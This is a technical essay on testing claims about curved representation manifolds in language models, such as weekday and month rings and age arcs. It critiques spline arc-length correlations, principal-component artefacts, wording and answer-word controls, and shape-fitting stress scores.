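### Drawing the curve

A cubic spline joins neighbouring points with stretches, each described by one cubic polynomial per coordinate. Where two stretches meet, they have the same position, slope and second derivative, so the curve has no corners. An open curve through $n$ points has $n-1$ stretches, so each coordinate has $4n-4$ coefficients. The points and the smooth joins determine all but two of them. A natural spline fixes the last two by setting the second derivative to zero at both ends. A periodic spline instead adds a stretch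 from the last point back to the first, with the same smooth join there. Wurgaft and colleagues use natural splines for letters and ages and periodic ones for weekdays and months.

The spline is a function $s(u)$ that turns a single number $u$ into a point among the hidden states, so each centroid needs a value of $u$. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues use the known order. For weekdays and months, they use the angle of each centroid in the plane of the first two principal components:

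$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(\text{PC}_2, \text{PC}_1)$$

The order of the days then comes from the hidden states, but the researcher chooses whether to close the curve, and a periodic spline will make a loop out of any set of points. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that the method needs labelled centroids, an order and a choice between an open and a closed curve before fitting starts.

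The angle also depends on which ring dominates the first two components. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged the seven days of the week in a scrambled circular order and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of neighbouring pairs from it. The first two components of the averaged hidden states still showed the calendar ring, while the third and fourth showed the scrambled one. The angle would have put the days in calendar order and missed the scrambled order, which the model needed for the task.

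Gupta and colleagues supply the order themselves, fitting a periodic spline through the seven centroids in weekday order. To check a supplied order, one can find the shortest closed tour through the centroids and see whether it matches. Seven points have 360 possible closed tours, so the shortest is unlikely to follow the calendar by chance.

The spacing of the $u$ values also affects the shape of the curve. Take three points at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If their $u$ values are 0, 1 and 2, the natural spline reaches 1.10 on the first axis before it comes back to the third point. If the values are 0, 0.2 and 1.2, it reaches 1.80, because it arrives at the second point much faster. If two months have nearly the same angle but their centroids are far apart, the curve could bulge in a similar way, and any bulge adds to the arc length.

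### Keeping the outputs valid

The behaviour centroids need an extra step. The square roots of the probabilities in a distribution form a vector of length one, so all the centroids lie on a sphere. A curve drawn in ordinary space would leave the sphere between the centroids. For example, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), and squaring its coordinates gives two probabilities of 0.25, which sum to 0.5 instead of 1.

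Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by fitting the spline on a flat space that touches the sphere at a base point $b_*$. The base point is the average of the square-root centroids, rescaled to length one. They move each centroid $\sqrt{b}$ to the flat space with the log map:

$$t = \frac{\varphi}{\sin\varphi}\left(\sqrt{b} - \cos\varphi\; b_*\right), \qquad \cos\varphi = \sqrt{b}\cdot b_*$$

The vector $t$ points from the base point towards the centroid, and its length is the distance between them along the sphere. After fitting the spline to these vectors, they use the reverse operation, the exponential map, to return each point of the curve to the sphere:

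$$\exp(t) = \cos\lVert t\rVert\; b_* + \sin\lVert t\rVert\; \frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert}$$

The squares of the entries now always add up to one, but a small entry can still become negative where the curve bulges. Squaring would turn it into a positive probability, so it's worth checking the curve for negative entries.

### Arc length and multidimensional scaling

To measure the arc length between two centroids, Wurgaft and colleagues divide the stretch of $u$ between them into 150 equal parts and add up the short straight distances:

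$$L_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{150} \lVert s(u_k) - s(u_{k-1}) \rVert$$

Distance along a closed curve is measured along the shorter of the two routes. For the outputs, arc length is a sum of short Hellinger distances, so it can exceed 1 even though a single Hellinger distance can't. Oozeer and colleagues found that moving hidden states along the age spline moved the outputs along paths with an average length of 8.1. They interpret this as a sign that the spline overshoots. However, two ages drawn at random from 10 to 100 are about 31 years apart on average, so a path through every age in between would reach that length if each year added a Hellinger distance of only 0.27.

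Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map of points. The classical version squares the distances, subtracts the row and column means, adds back the overall mean and multiplies by −1/2. The leading eigenvectors of the resulting table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the coordinates. Wurgaft and colleagues apply the method separately to the chord lengths among the activation centroids, the arc lengths among the activation centroids, and the arc lengths among the behaviour centroids. The two maps made from arc lengths match closely, while the map made from chord lengths looks warped.

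For an open curve, this match is guaranteed. The arc length from C to E is the sum of the arc lengths from C to D and from D to E, so multidimensional scaling must place the letters on a straight line in the order the researcher supplied, whatever the points or the order. Only the spacing along the line depends on the model. Plots made from chord lengths are more informative, because chord lengths don't have to add up in this way.

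### The published correlations

To compare the manifolds numerically, Wurgaft and colleagues correlate arc lengths on the activation manifold with those on the output manifold. Where there are few centroids, they add points between them: four on the path between each pair of weekdays and one for each pair of months or letters. They also correlate the activation chords with the same output arc lengths. The table includes three experiments discussed below, in which the values are places on a grid, places on a cylinder and positions of a car.

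| Concept | Activation arc length with output arc length | Activation chord with output arc length |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 9 × 9 cylinder | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Car position | 0.99 | 0.06 |

They conclude that the two manifolds are approximately isometric, meaning distances along one roughly match distances along the other, up to a constant factor.

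On a perfect flat circle, chords and arc lengths correlate at about 0.98, so the 0.89 for weekdays in the chord column suggests that the ring bends out of its plane. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, saw this bending in Mistral 7B, where the loops of weekdays and months look circular from above but weave up and down along a third component.

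### Why arc lengths agree so easily

A worked example shows how little the arc-length correlation requires. Take five points in a fixed order. The steps between neighbours are 1.0, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.2 among the hidden states, and 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.7 among the outputs. The steps correlate at −0.4, so where one curve has a long step the other tends to have a short one. The five points form ten pairs, with these arc lengths:

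| Steps apart | Among hidden states | Among outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 1.2 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 | 2.0, 2.4, 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.2, 3.4 | 3.3, 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The ten arc lengths on the two curves correlate at 0.96. Both curves pass through the points in the same order, and an arc length is a sum of steps, so points four steps apart are far apart on both curves.

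The correlation is even higher for longer sequences. If the steps on the two curves were random and unrelated, with a standard deviation of half their mean, the expected correlation between arc lengths would be about 0.993 for 91 points, the number of ages. To reach the reported value of 0.999, by the same rough calculation, unrelated steps would have to stay within about 20% of their average for ages and about 10% for letters. They could vary by about 10% for weekdays and 40% for months and still give the published values. The results therefore show that the steps are either fairly even on both curves or uneven in the same places, and only the second would mean that the two geometries match in detail.

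A curve can have equal steps even if the centroids have no meaningful arrangement. If the centroids for the seven days are all equally far apart in both spaces, they have no order, because no day is closer to one day than to another. But if a researcher draws a closed curve through them in calendar order and spaces the days evenly, the seven steps are identical in each space, and the arc lengths between centroids correlate at exactly 1. Any scrambled order gives the same result, as long as both curves use it.

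Noise in the centroids also makes the measured steps between them more even. Suppose the true distance between neighbouring ages is 0.05 in some places and 0.15 in others, and each centroid has an error with a squared length of 0.01, spread over many directions. The measured steps are then about 0.15 and 0.21, so a threefold difference shrinks to 1.4-fold. The spline keeps these errors because it passes exactly through every centroid. Averaging over too few questions could raise the correlation between arc lengths instead of lowering it.

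Wurgaft and colleagues guard against inflated correlations by leaving out pairs of points that lie on the same path between two centroids, because the distance between such points is only part of that path's length. But every remaining distance on the weekday curve is still a sum of the same seven steps or parts of them, so distant pairs have large arc lengths in both spaces. They add no extra points for ages, so every pair of ages lies on a path of its own. Taken literally, the rule would exclude all 4,095 pairs, so presumably it does not apply to ages.

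The low correlations for chords are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare a straight-line distance in one space with a distance along a curve in the other. Hellinger chords stop growing once two distributions no longer overlap, while arc lengths continue to grow. Suppose that in both spaces the chord between two ages grows with the square root of the age difference up to ten years and then stays constant. The chords in the two spaces then correlate at 1, but if arc length grows evenly with age, activation chords correlate with output arc lengths at only 0.51. The published 0.36 for ages could arise in a similar way, even if straight-line distances in the two spaces agreed well.

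The car experiment has the same difficulty. Its activation manifold bends until the valley wall and the goal, which are at opposite ends of the track, lie close together. This is why chord lengths correlate with output arc lengths at only 0.06. Arc lengths along the activation manifold correlate with output arc lengths at 0.99, but both curves follow the car's position in the same order, and the "output" probabilities come from the hidden states.

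### A grid and a cylinder learned from the prompt

Weekdays and ages have an order that the model could have learned from its training text. Park and colleagues removed this possibility by assigning unrelated common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", to places on a grid. The prompt lists the words visited on a random walk, where each step moves to a neighbouring word on the grid. To continue the walk correctly, the model has to predict a neighbour of the current word, and it can learn which words are neighbours only from the prompt.

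Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states of each word over the latest 50 words of the walk. As the walk grew longer, the averages in Llama-3.1-8B gradually formed the grid. The same happened with a ring, where "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, as they were in the prompt's ring. The grid was wider in the middle and narrower at the edges. They attribute this to frequency, because a random walk visits the inner places more often.

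Wurgaft and colleagues use a 5 × 5 grid and a 9 × 9 cylinder, which is a grid with two opposite sides joined. Their walks contain 2,048 words and never step straight back. They average the hidden states at the last word by its place on the graph. Since the places vary in two directions, they fit a surface, with a thin-plate spline:

$$f(u) = a_0 + A u + \sum_i w_i\, r_i^2 \log r_i, \qquad r_i = \lVert u - u_i \rVert$$

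Here $u$ is a position on the graph, given by row and column, $u_i$ is the position of centroid $i$, and $a_0$, $A$ and the $w_i$ are coefficients. The formula gives the surface that passes through every centroid with the least total bending. To close the cylinder, they copy each centroid one full turn in both directions and leave out the part of $Au$ that grows steadily around the cylinder.

The coordinates $u_i$ are the true rows and columns. The compared paths are straight lines in those coordinates, so both surfaces again start from the same supplied layout. We should expect a large arc length between opposite corners of the grid on almost any surface fitted this way.

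The outputs of this task make the comparison especially doubtful. On a square grid, two adjacent places never have a neighbour in common. A model that only ever predicted allowed words would give completely different words at adjacent places, so the Hellinger distance between them would be 1, the maximum. Two places that touch diagonally share two neighbours, so if each has four equally likely neighbours, their distance is only 0.71. The outputs of such a model would not form a grid when measured by chords, because diagonal places would be closer than adjacent ones. This can't be seen from arc lengths, because the long steps between adjacent places still add up to longer paths between distant ones. Llama doesn't predict only allowed words, but on the cylinder it gives them more than 80% of the probability. Wurgaft and colleagues report no output chords, so we can't tell from their results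 whether Llama's outputs have this problem.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) applies a more direct test to the same task by correlating distances between hidden states with distances on the graph. It also finds that the layout becomes clearer as the walk grows longer, but reports that models often cannot use the layout flexibly, for instance when an instruction separates the walk from the word they must predict.

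### Tests that say more

The most direct improvement is to correlate the steps themselves, which gives −0.4 instead of 0.96 in the five-point example. One can do the same for pairs two steps apart, which correlate at 0 in the example, and for each larger number of steps. This removes the part of the agreement that comes from the number of steps between points. With only seven weekdays, though, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be distinguishable from chance, even if the steps were independent. The 90 steps between ages and the 40 between adjacent places on the 5 × 5 grid allow a better test.

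Representational similarity analysis should compare chords in one space with chords in the other. If they correlate well, the two arrangements match, and that result doesn't depend on fitting a curve.

One can also test how much a curve contributes by refitting both curves with the points in the same scrambled order. If the five points above lie on a straight line in each space, joining them in the order third, first, fifth, second, fourth gives arc lengths that correlate at 0.997, higher than in the right order. If scrambled orders of the months or ages give about as high a correlation as the real order, the correlation is not evidence for the real order.

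None of these tests shows whether the curve is a good description. To check this, one can leave out a centroid, fit the spline to the rest, and measure how far the curve passes from the missing centroid. The curve has to come closer than a simpler guess, such as the midpoint between the two neighbours. This test is practical for ages, where leaving out one centroid makes a small gap, but severe for weekdays. It doesn't show whether the model ever produces hidden states between the centroids.

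Curved distances can also help where no order is available. *PersonaManifold* (2026) studies hidden states for different personas, the characters a model takes on. Distances along a graph of nearby points matched similarity in behaviour better than straight-line distances did, by 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points on the paper's score. The gain was 11 to 12 points for the pairs whose curved path was longest relative to the straight one, and 1 to 1.5 points where the two were nearly equal. This is better evidence for a curved geometry than two splines with a shared order, although 2 to 2.5 points of the gain came from rescaling the directions, before any curve was involved.

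### When distance along a manifold reflects distance in the concept

Modell and colleagues give mathematical conditions under which arc length is the right thing to measure. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year with the number of days from one to another. Their first hypothesis is that each value has its own representation, which changes without sudden jumps as the value changes. Under this hypothesis, the representations have the same basic form as the concept, so an interval becomes an open curve and a circle becomes a loop, though either may be stretched or bent.

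The second hypothesis concerns distance. It applies to representations of length one, and requires that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, the cosine similarity depends only on the distance $d$ between them and falls as that distance grows:

$$\cos\left(\phi(z), \phi(z')\right) = g\left(d(z,z')^2\right), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the representation of $z$. For vectors of length one, the squared chord is two minus twice the cosine. Since $g(0) = 1$, a short chord satisfies

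$$\lVert \phi(z)-\phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\, d^2$$

Short chords are therefore proportional to short distances in the concept, by the same factor everywhere. A path is made of many short chords, so its length on the manifold is

$$L_{\text{manifold}} = \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; L_{\text{concept}}$$

Long chords need not obey any such rule, which is why arc length could recover a concept's distances when chords fail to.

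The theorem requires a concept whose values are close together. If the values are separate, the first hypothesis implies only separate points, with no path between them. The theorem can therefore justify arc lengths for weekdays only if there are meaningful values between one day and the next, and Gupta and colleagues dispute that there are. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the splines of Wurgaft and colleagues, because activation centroids don't generally have length one.

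Modell and colleagues tested the theory on individual representations instead of answer centroids. They linked each representation to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes through these links, so they did not have to specify the order of the representations. For 365 dates in a commercial OpenAI model that converts text into vectors, the lengths of these routes correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For colours, the evidence that the distances matched was weak.

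The years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 show why order and distance need separate tests. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the distances between them did not match the number of years separating them, because recent years were farther apart. Modell and colleagues got a good fit, with a correlation of 0.99, when they replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

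This would have been easy to miss with a single correlation, because even if the years followed the logarithmic scale exactly, their arc lengths would still correlate at 0.93 with the plain difference in years. Modell and colleagues noticed the problem when they plotted one distance against the other and the points did not follow a regular line.

Their method also has weaknesses. A single false link between two distant parts of a curve can create a shortcut that makes many distances far too small, and they report that one often has to remove such links by hand. For the text vectors, the distances matched only after they kept just the first few principal components, although the discarded components often contained clear structure too. They suggest that the model represents similarity in a richer way than the simple scales they compared it with.

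## Ruling out chance, wording and the answer word

Weekday centroids can form a ring even if the model has no organised concept of weekdays. The order could be due to chance, or the plotting method could have bent the points into a curve. The centroids could also reflect the wording of the questions or the word the model is about to write. A balanced question set rules out another explanation, shared starting values, but the others need separate checks.

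### Chance order and chance flatness

The seven days of the week can go round a ring in 360 orders, so a random order would match the calendar 0.3% of the time. The twelve months have almost 20 million orders, so a random order would almost never match.

These odds apply to a single plot chosen in advance. Checking three pairs of principal components in each of 32 layers gives 96 plots. If the plots were independent, at least one would show the calendar order by luck 23% of the time. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real figure is lower, but it's still best to choose the layer and components before looking. Counting near misses as successes also raises the odds. Seven other orders differ from the calendar only by one swapped pair of neighbours, and including them raises the chance for a single plot from 0.3% to 2.2%.

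Judging whether such a ring lies in a plane also requires a baseline. People often infer that it does when the first two principal components account for much of the variation among the centroids. Seven equidistant points, which have no particular arrangement, vary equally in six perpendicular directions, so any two of these account for 33% of the variation. For twelve equidistant points, there are eleven directions, and any two account for 18%. If the first two components of a weekday plot account for 40%, the seven centroids are hardly flatter than equidistant points.

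The baseline is higher when the noise is concentrated in a few directions, because principal component analysis picks the directions with the most variation. Seven random points in ten dimensions have roughly 60% of their variation in the first two components, compared with slightly more than 33% in thousands of dimensions. Hidden states have thousands of entries but vary mostly in far fewer directions. The safest way to get a baseline is therefore to shuffle the answers among the questions, recompute the centroids and their components, and measure how much of the variation the first two account for.

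### Curves that principal components create

If a model's hidden state moved one unit with each year of Bob's age, and every yearly step were perpendicular to all the others, the path from age 10 to age 100 would have no overall shape. Yet the first two principal components would account for 76% of the variation among the 91 centroids, and a plot of them would show an arch. The first component would trace half a wave across the ages, and the second a full wave.

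Something similar happens when the order wraps around. The table shows the share of variation that falls in the first two components for each of three arrangements. In the middle row, the steps between neighbours are as unrelated as they can be on a path that returns to its start.

| Arrangement | 7 centroids | 12 centroids |
|---|---|---|
| All equally far apart | 33% | 18% |
| Closed path with unrelated steps | 66% | 63% |
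| Flat, regular ring | 100% | 100% |

The closed path also looks like a perfect ring when plotted, but the distances in the full space distinguish it from a flat ring. Days three steps apart on the closed path are 1.4 times as far from each other as neighbouring days are, compared with 2.25 times on a flat ring.

Statisticians have long known the arch as the horseshoe effect. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, explain how it arises from points that lie evenly along a straight line. With the exact distances, multidimensional scaling recovers the line. But in many datasets only the distances between near neighbours are reliable, so they replaced each distance $d$ with $1 - e^{-d}$, which hardly changes short distances but levels off for long ones. For points from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, the first two coordinates become approximately

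$$\sqrt{0.07}\,\sin\!\big(3.67\,(x - \tfrac12)\big), \qquad \sqrt{0.02}\,\cos\!\big(6.39\,(x - \tfrac12)\big)$$

which trace a horseshoe.

Their real example uses the 2005 voting records of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. The distance between two members was roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and the order of members along each broadly matched independent ratings of how liberal they were. The order was therefore informative, but the bend arose only because the distances levelled off. Hellinger distance levels off too, so we should expect the behaviour centroids for ages to form an arch even if the model treats age as a straight line.

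An open curve, such as a horseshoe, can pass the test of cyclic order. If the seven days ran along it from Monday to Sunday, a tour that joined the two ends would still visit them in calendar order. The gap between Sunday and Monday shows whether the week wraps around. On a ring, Sunday is about as close to Monday as Tuesday is. In the horseshoe above, the distance between the two ends is 97% of the curve's greatest width.

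Neuroscientists have met the same problem. When Shinn applied principal component analysis to smooth signals that were shifted in time or space, the components came out as waves, called "phantom oscillations". Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss this result in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* and warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar components, which makes it hard to say what a particular component means.

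This happens because the similarity between two points in such data depends mainly on how far apart they are in the order. The components that best summarise these similarities are waves. On a cycle, the waves come in sine and cosine pairs, and plotting one member of a pair against the other gives a circle. The next pair goes round twice as fast. Modell and colleagues saw the weekday and month loops weave along a third component. That component could be one of these faster waves, so the weaving needn't represent anything besides the calendar.

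A ring among the first two components is therefore good evidence that similarity falls with distance around the cycle. This is a real property of the hidden states, but it can be read directly from the table of distances, so the roundness of the plot adds little.

### The wording of the questions

The wording of a factual question can reveal its answer, for instance when a person's name sounds Japanese. Rana used two controls to measure how much this matters.

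The first control was the answer shuffling that lowered readability to 6–8%. He swapped answers only between facts of the same kind, gave every wording of a fact the same new answer, and averaged the results over five shuffles.

In the second control, he replaced the hidden states with vectors computed from the spelling of the question. He counted every sequence of two to four characters, gave less weight to sequences that occur in many questions, and compressed the counts to 256 numbers. Readability was 11% to 18%, slightly above chance. Spelling therefore explains only a small part of the 86% to 94% that he gets from late hidden states. This control doesn't account for what a model has learned about a name beyond its spelling.

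He then varied the questions from which he built the centroids. In one test, he used a single relation, such as citizenship, and measured readability on the other relations with the same kind of answer, such as the countries of towns and films. In another, he used only the plain questions and tested on the rewordings. The table gives readability at 90% of depth for these tests and for a third, covered in the next part, in which he removed the output directions of the answer words.

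| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard centroids | 94% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Tested on other relations | 91% | 85% | 90% | 76% |
| Tested on other wordings | 94% | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Output directions removed | 94% | 90% | 91% | 85% |

Rewording the questions has almost no effect on readability. Changing the relation lowers it more, especially in Llama-3.2-1B. The test leaves out sports, which are the hardest answers to read. Without them, standard readability is at least 89% in every model, so Llama-3.2-1B loses at least 13 points when the relation changes. Its country centroids seem to contain more information about the type of fact than those of the larger models.

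Transfer between relations doesn't rule out every influence of the subject's name. Argentine people, towns and films often have Spanish names, so a centroid built from people could identify towns partly by the language of their names. Rana's comparison between models is better evidence, because the question stays the same and only the answer differs. When two models disagreed, each model's hidden state at the onset layer was closer to its centroid for its own answer than to its centroid for the other model's answer in 66% to 88% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

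### Preparation for the answer word

Argentina's centroid might still reflect only that the model is preparing to write "Argentina". To test a simple version of this explanation, Rana used the model's unembedding vectors, one for each token. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its unembedding vector and the normalised final hidden state. The part of a hidden state that lies along the vector for "Argentina" therefore contributes directly to that word's score.

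Rana took the unembedding vectors of every token in all 62 answer names and removed each hidden state's components along them. When he rebuilt the centroids, readability was at most one point lower, as the last row of the table shows. Removing the same number of random directions in Llama-3.1-8B made no difference. The centroids therefore contain more than the output directions of the answer names.

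But he points out that a plan to say the word could survive this removal. The plan may form along other directions in the middle of the network, and later layers may then convert it into the output direction. Even at 90% of depth, Llama-3.1-8B has about three layers left to do this. The removal also leaves the unembedding vectors of related words, such as "Argentine".

Two further tests could help show whether a centroid represents the concept or the model's plan to write the answer word. The first is to ask the model to repeat the word "Argentina" without asking a question about the country. If the hidden state before the repeated word lay as close to Argentina's centroid as the hidden states of real questions do, the centroid would mostly reflect the coming word. The second is to ask for the capital of a person's country of citizenship. A hidden state near Argentina's centroid just before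 the model writes "Buenos Aires" would be evidence that the centroid represents the country.

Gupta and colleagues ran a related check on the output distribution, which changes in steps when an early hidden state is moved around the weekday ring. To test whether the weekday names alone caused the steps, they removed all weekday words, including common abbreviations, and recomputed the remaining probabilities. The steps became smaller but did not disappear. A random set of other tokens showed a similar but weaker pattern. The tokens that followed the pattern most strongly were no more similar to the weekdays in their unembedding vectors than random tokens were. Position on the ring therefore affects more than the choice among seven words, at least when the hidden state is changed early in the network.

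### Scoring rival shapes against each other

A plot that looks like a circle might fit another shape just as well. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to compare how well several shapes fit the same hidden states. The method uses individual hidden states instead of centroids and has four steps.

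1. Give each hidden state $x_i$ a label $y_i$. For dates, the label runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December.

2. Choose a shape, which determines the ideal distance $d_{ij}$ between any two labels. For a line, it is the difference $\delta$ between the labels. For a circle, it is the chord $2\sin(\pi \min(\delta, 1-\delta))$. For clusters, it is 0 if the labels are equal and 1 otherwise.

3. Find the linear map $W$, here into three dimensions, that brings the distances between the mapped hidden states as close as possible to the ideal distances.

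4. Apply $W$ to hidden states that played no part in the fit, and calculate the stress:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \big(\lVert W x_i - W x_j\rVert - d_{ij}\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2}$$

The best-fitting shape is the one with the lowest stress. A perfect fit has a stress of 0, and a map that sends every hidden state to the same point has a stress of 1.

Tiblias and colleagues tested seven shapes on eight versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people and ended with an unfinished sentence, such as "The first person that took a bus was". The table shows the winning shapes at the last token of the prompt.

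| Values | Winning shape | Models out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the year | Circle | 7 |
| Seasons | Clusters | 8 |
| Warm or cold months | Clusters | 4 |
| Durations | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| How often something happens | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Historical events, 1900 to 2000 | Semicircle | 6 |
| Times of day | Circle | 7 |
| Parts of the day | Clusters | 8 |

The same dates formed a circle when the prompt asked who came first, and clusters when it asked who was born in a certain season. The arrangement therefore depends on the question as well as the concept. A set of questions about weekdays shows only how the model arranges weekdays for that kind of question.

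The best-scoring shape may still not fit well. Tiblias and colleagues score each shape by minus the logarithm of the stress, so higher is better. The best shapes for times of day score only 1.1 to 1.5, compared with 2.1 to 3.3 for dates. In three models, a line for durations scored about 0.5 with randomly assigned labels and 2.2 to 2.6 with the real ones, which shows that the method doesn't find a good line in just any data. The evidence for logarithmic lines is weaker, because the durations and frequencies in the prompts were themselves spaced roughly logarithmically. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that this spacing could have produced the result.

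The scores of different shapes are often close, and repeated cross-validation left some ties, so they drew 500 bootstrap samples and tested the rankings across them. But drawing more bootstrap samples does not add data. If a circle beat a semicircle in 300 of 500 samples, a test that treated the samples as independent would put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 100,000, even though the semicircle won 40% of the time. The share of samples in which a shape wins is easier to interpret than that probability.

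The method is particularly weak for small sets such as the weekdays. Suppose that the hidden states form seven tight clusters, all equally far apart, with no calendar order. A linear map can send these clusters to any seven points, including points around a perfect calendar circle. Hidden states from held-out questions fall into the same clusters and land on the same circle, so the stress stays near 0. The cluster hypothesis would have a higher stress, about 0.03 even in a good arrangement, because at most four points can be equally far apart in three dimensions. The method would therefore favour the circle even though the clusters are the true description.

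One should swap the labels of whole days, so that every Tuesday question is labelled Friday, for example, and fit the circle again. If scrambled weeks fit as well as the real one, the circle came from the flexibility of the map. Shuffling labels from question to question would not reveal this, because it breaks up the clusters and raises the stress of every shape. Using six dimensions would also make the test of the cluster hypothesis fair. Flexibility is less of a problem for dates, because a map into three dimensions can't place hundreds of them in arbitrary positions.

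### Rings in word counts

A ring can pass all these checks and still have a simple origin in the training text. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found a ring of months without using a language model. They divided Wikipedia text into chunks and made a table of which chunks contained each of the 10,000 most frequent words, with one column per word. "January" shared chunks with "February" and "December" more often than with "August". When they applied principal component analysis to the columns for the twelve months, the months formed a circle in the first two components.

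They then trained a small network to compress these records into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct them. The network's vectors for the months also formed a circle. This arrangement saves space because words that occur together can help to reconstruct each other. For example, "December" in a chunk is evidence for "Christmas". When the network had to compress less, the vectors for the months became closer to perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The first ten Roman numerals kept their order for longer. Whether a circle appears can therefore depend on both the text and how much a model has to compress.

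Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why the result is a circle. They assume that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, apart from how common each month is:

$$P_{ij} = P_i\,P_j\,C(\text{time between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Here $P_i$ is the frequency of month $i$, $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which months $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, and $C$ falls as the time between them grows. Simple word-embedding models learn one vector per word, such that the dot product of two vectors approximates $\log(P_{ij}/(P_iP_j))$. That dot product then also depends only on the time between the months, so the components have to be waves, as in the smooth signals above. Up to a constant factor, the vector for month $i$ is

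$$\Big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{12},\ a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi i}{12},\ \dots\Big)$$

If co-occurrence falls exponentially with time, which matches their data well, the sizes of the waves are approximately

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly the association fades. The slowest wave is the largest, so the first two components show a circle. For twelve months, the circle accounts for between 18% and 63% of the variation, depending on $\sigma$, if the vectors are long enough to hold all the waves. These limits are the first two rows of the table of arrangements above.

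For a sequence with two ends, such as historical years, the same exponential pattern gives an open curve like the horseshoe of Diaconis and colleagues. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted curves in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of large language models.

The month ring can form without lists such as "January, February, March". Karkada and colleagues removed all the co-occurrences between months from their table of word statistics, and embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left May out of this plot.) The information came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more often with "August". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

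The ring still contains correct information about the calendar, because people write about what happens at each time of year and their words follow the seasons. But its origin in word patterns makes it weaker evidence about what the model does with the months, since a table of word counts, which can't answer questions, contains the same ring.

Karkada and colleagues argue that such structure matters because models use it when they compute, and they cite *Arithmetic in the Wild* as an example. Gupta and colleagues cite the same paper as a counterexample, and their reading better fits its finding of base-10 addition.

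The word statistics could also explain a ring at the answer slot. To write "Wednesday", the model needs a late hidden state that gives a high score to the unembedding vector for "Wednesday". If the unembedding vectors of the seven days form a ring because of word statistics, the centroids at layer 28 could inherit it. Rana's removal test would help here, by removing the output directions of all the weekday tokens and checking whether what remains of the centroids still follows the calendar.

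Some rings can't come from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on modular addition with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so no pair occurred more often than any other. The network still learned a ring, because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation. It answered 94% of the sums correctly when they kept only the ring's directions, but only 3% when they removed them. They found a similar contrast in a network that had learned a map of US cities to work out which of two cities lay further north or west.

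For a language model, one can compare the distances between centroids with the distances between simple word embeddings for the same answers. If the two match closely, word statistics are enough to explain the arrangement. If the centroids follow an order that could not have come from the training text, such as the scrambled week that Park and colleagues gave in the prompt, the model must have learned that order from the prompt.

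## What the average hides: spread, mixtures and the space between centroids

A centroid can lie where the model never produces a hidden state. Suppose half of the questions in an answer group have hidden states near −1 along some direction, and the other half near +1. Their mean is 0, but none of the hidden states are near 0. Statisticians call such a group a mixture. One example is the March questions at layer 18, which have separate codes for the sums 3 and 15.

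A curve through the centroids adds many more such points, because the spline formula determines every point between them. Of the 91 points that Wurgaft and colleagues compared for the weekday correlation, seven are averages of recorded hidden states and the other 84 are interpolated.

Distances between centroids can be correct even if the space between them is empty, but any claim that this space has meaning needs separate evidence.

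### Telling a mixture from ordinary scatter

Checking whether any individual hidden states lie near the centroid is misleading in many dimensions, because even a single, ordinary cluster is empty around its mean. If a group's hidden states scatter with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions, their distance from the mean is about 10 on average, and almost none come closer than 7.

It's better to look along a few directions at a time. One can plot the individual hidden states in the same plane as the centroids, then plot each answer group along the direction in which it varies most. Two humps in the second plot suggest a mixture, but a single hump doesn't rule one out, because two equal bell curves merge into one hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

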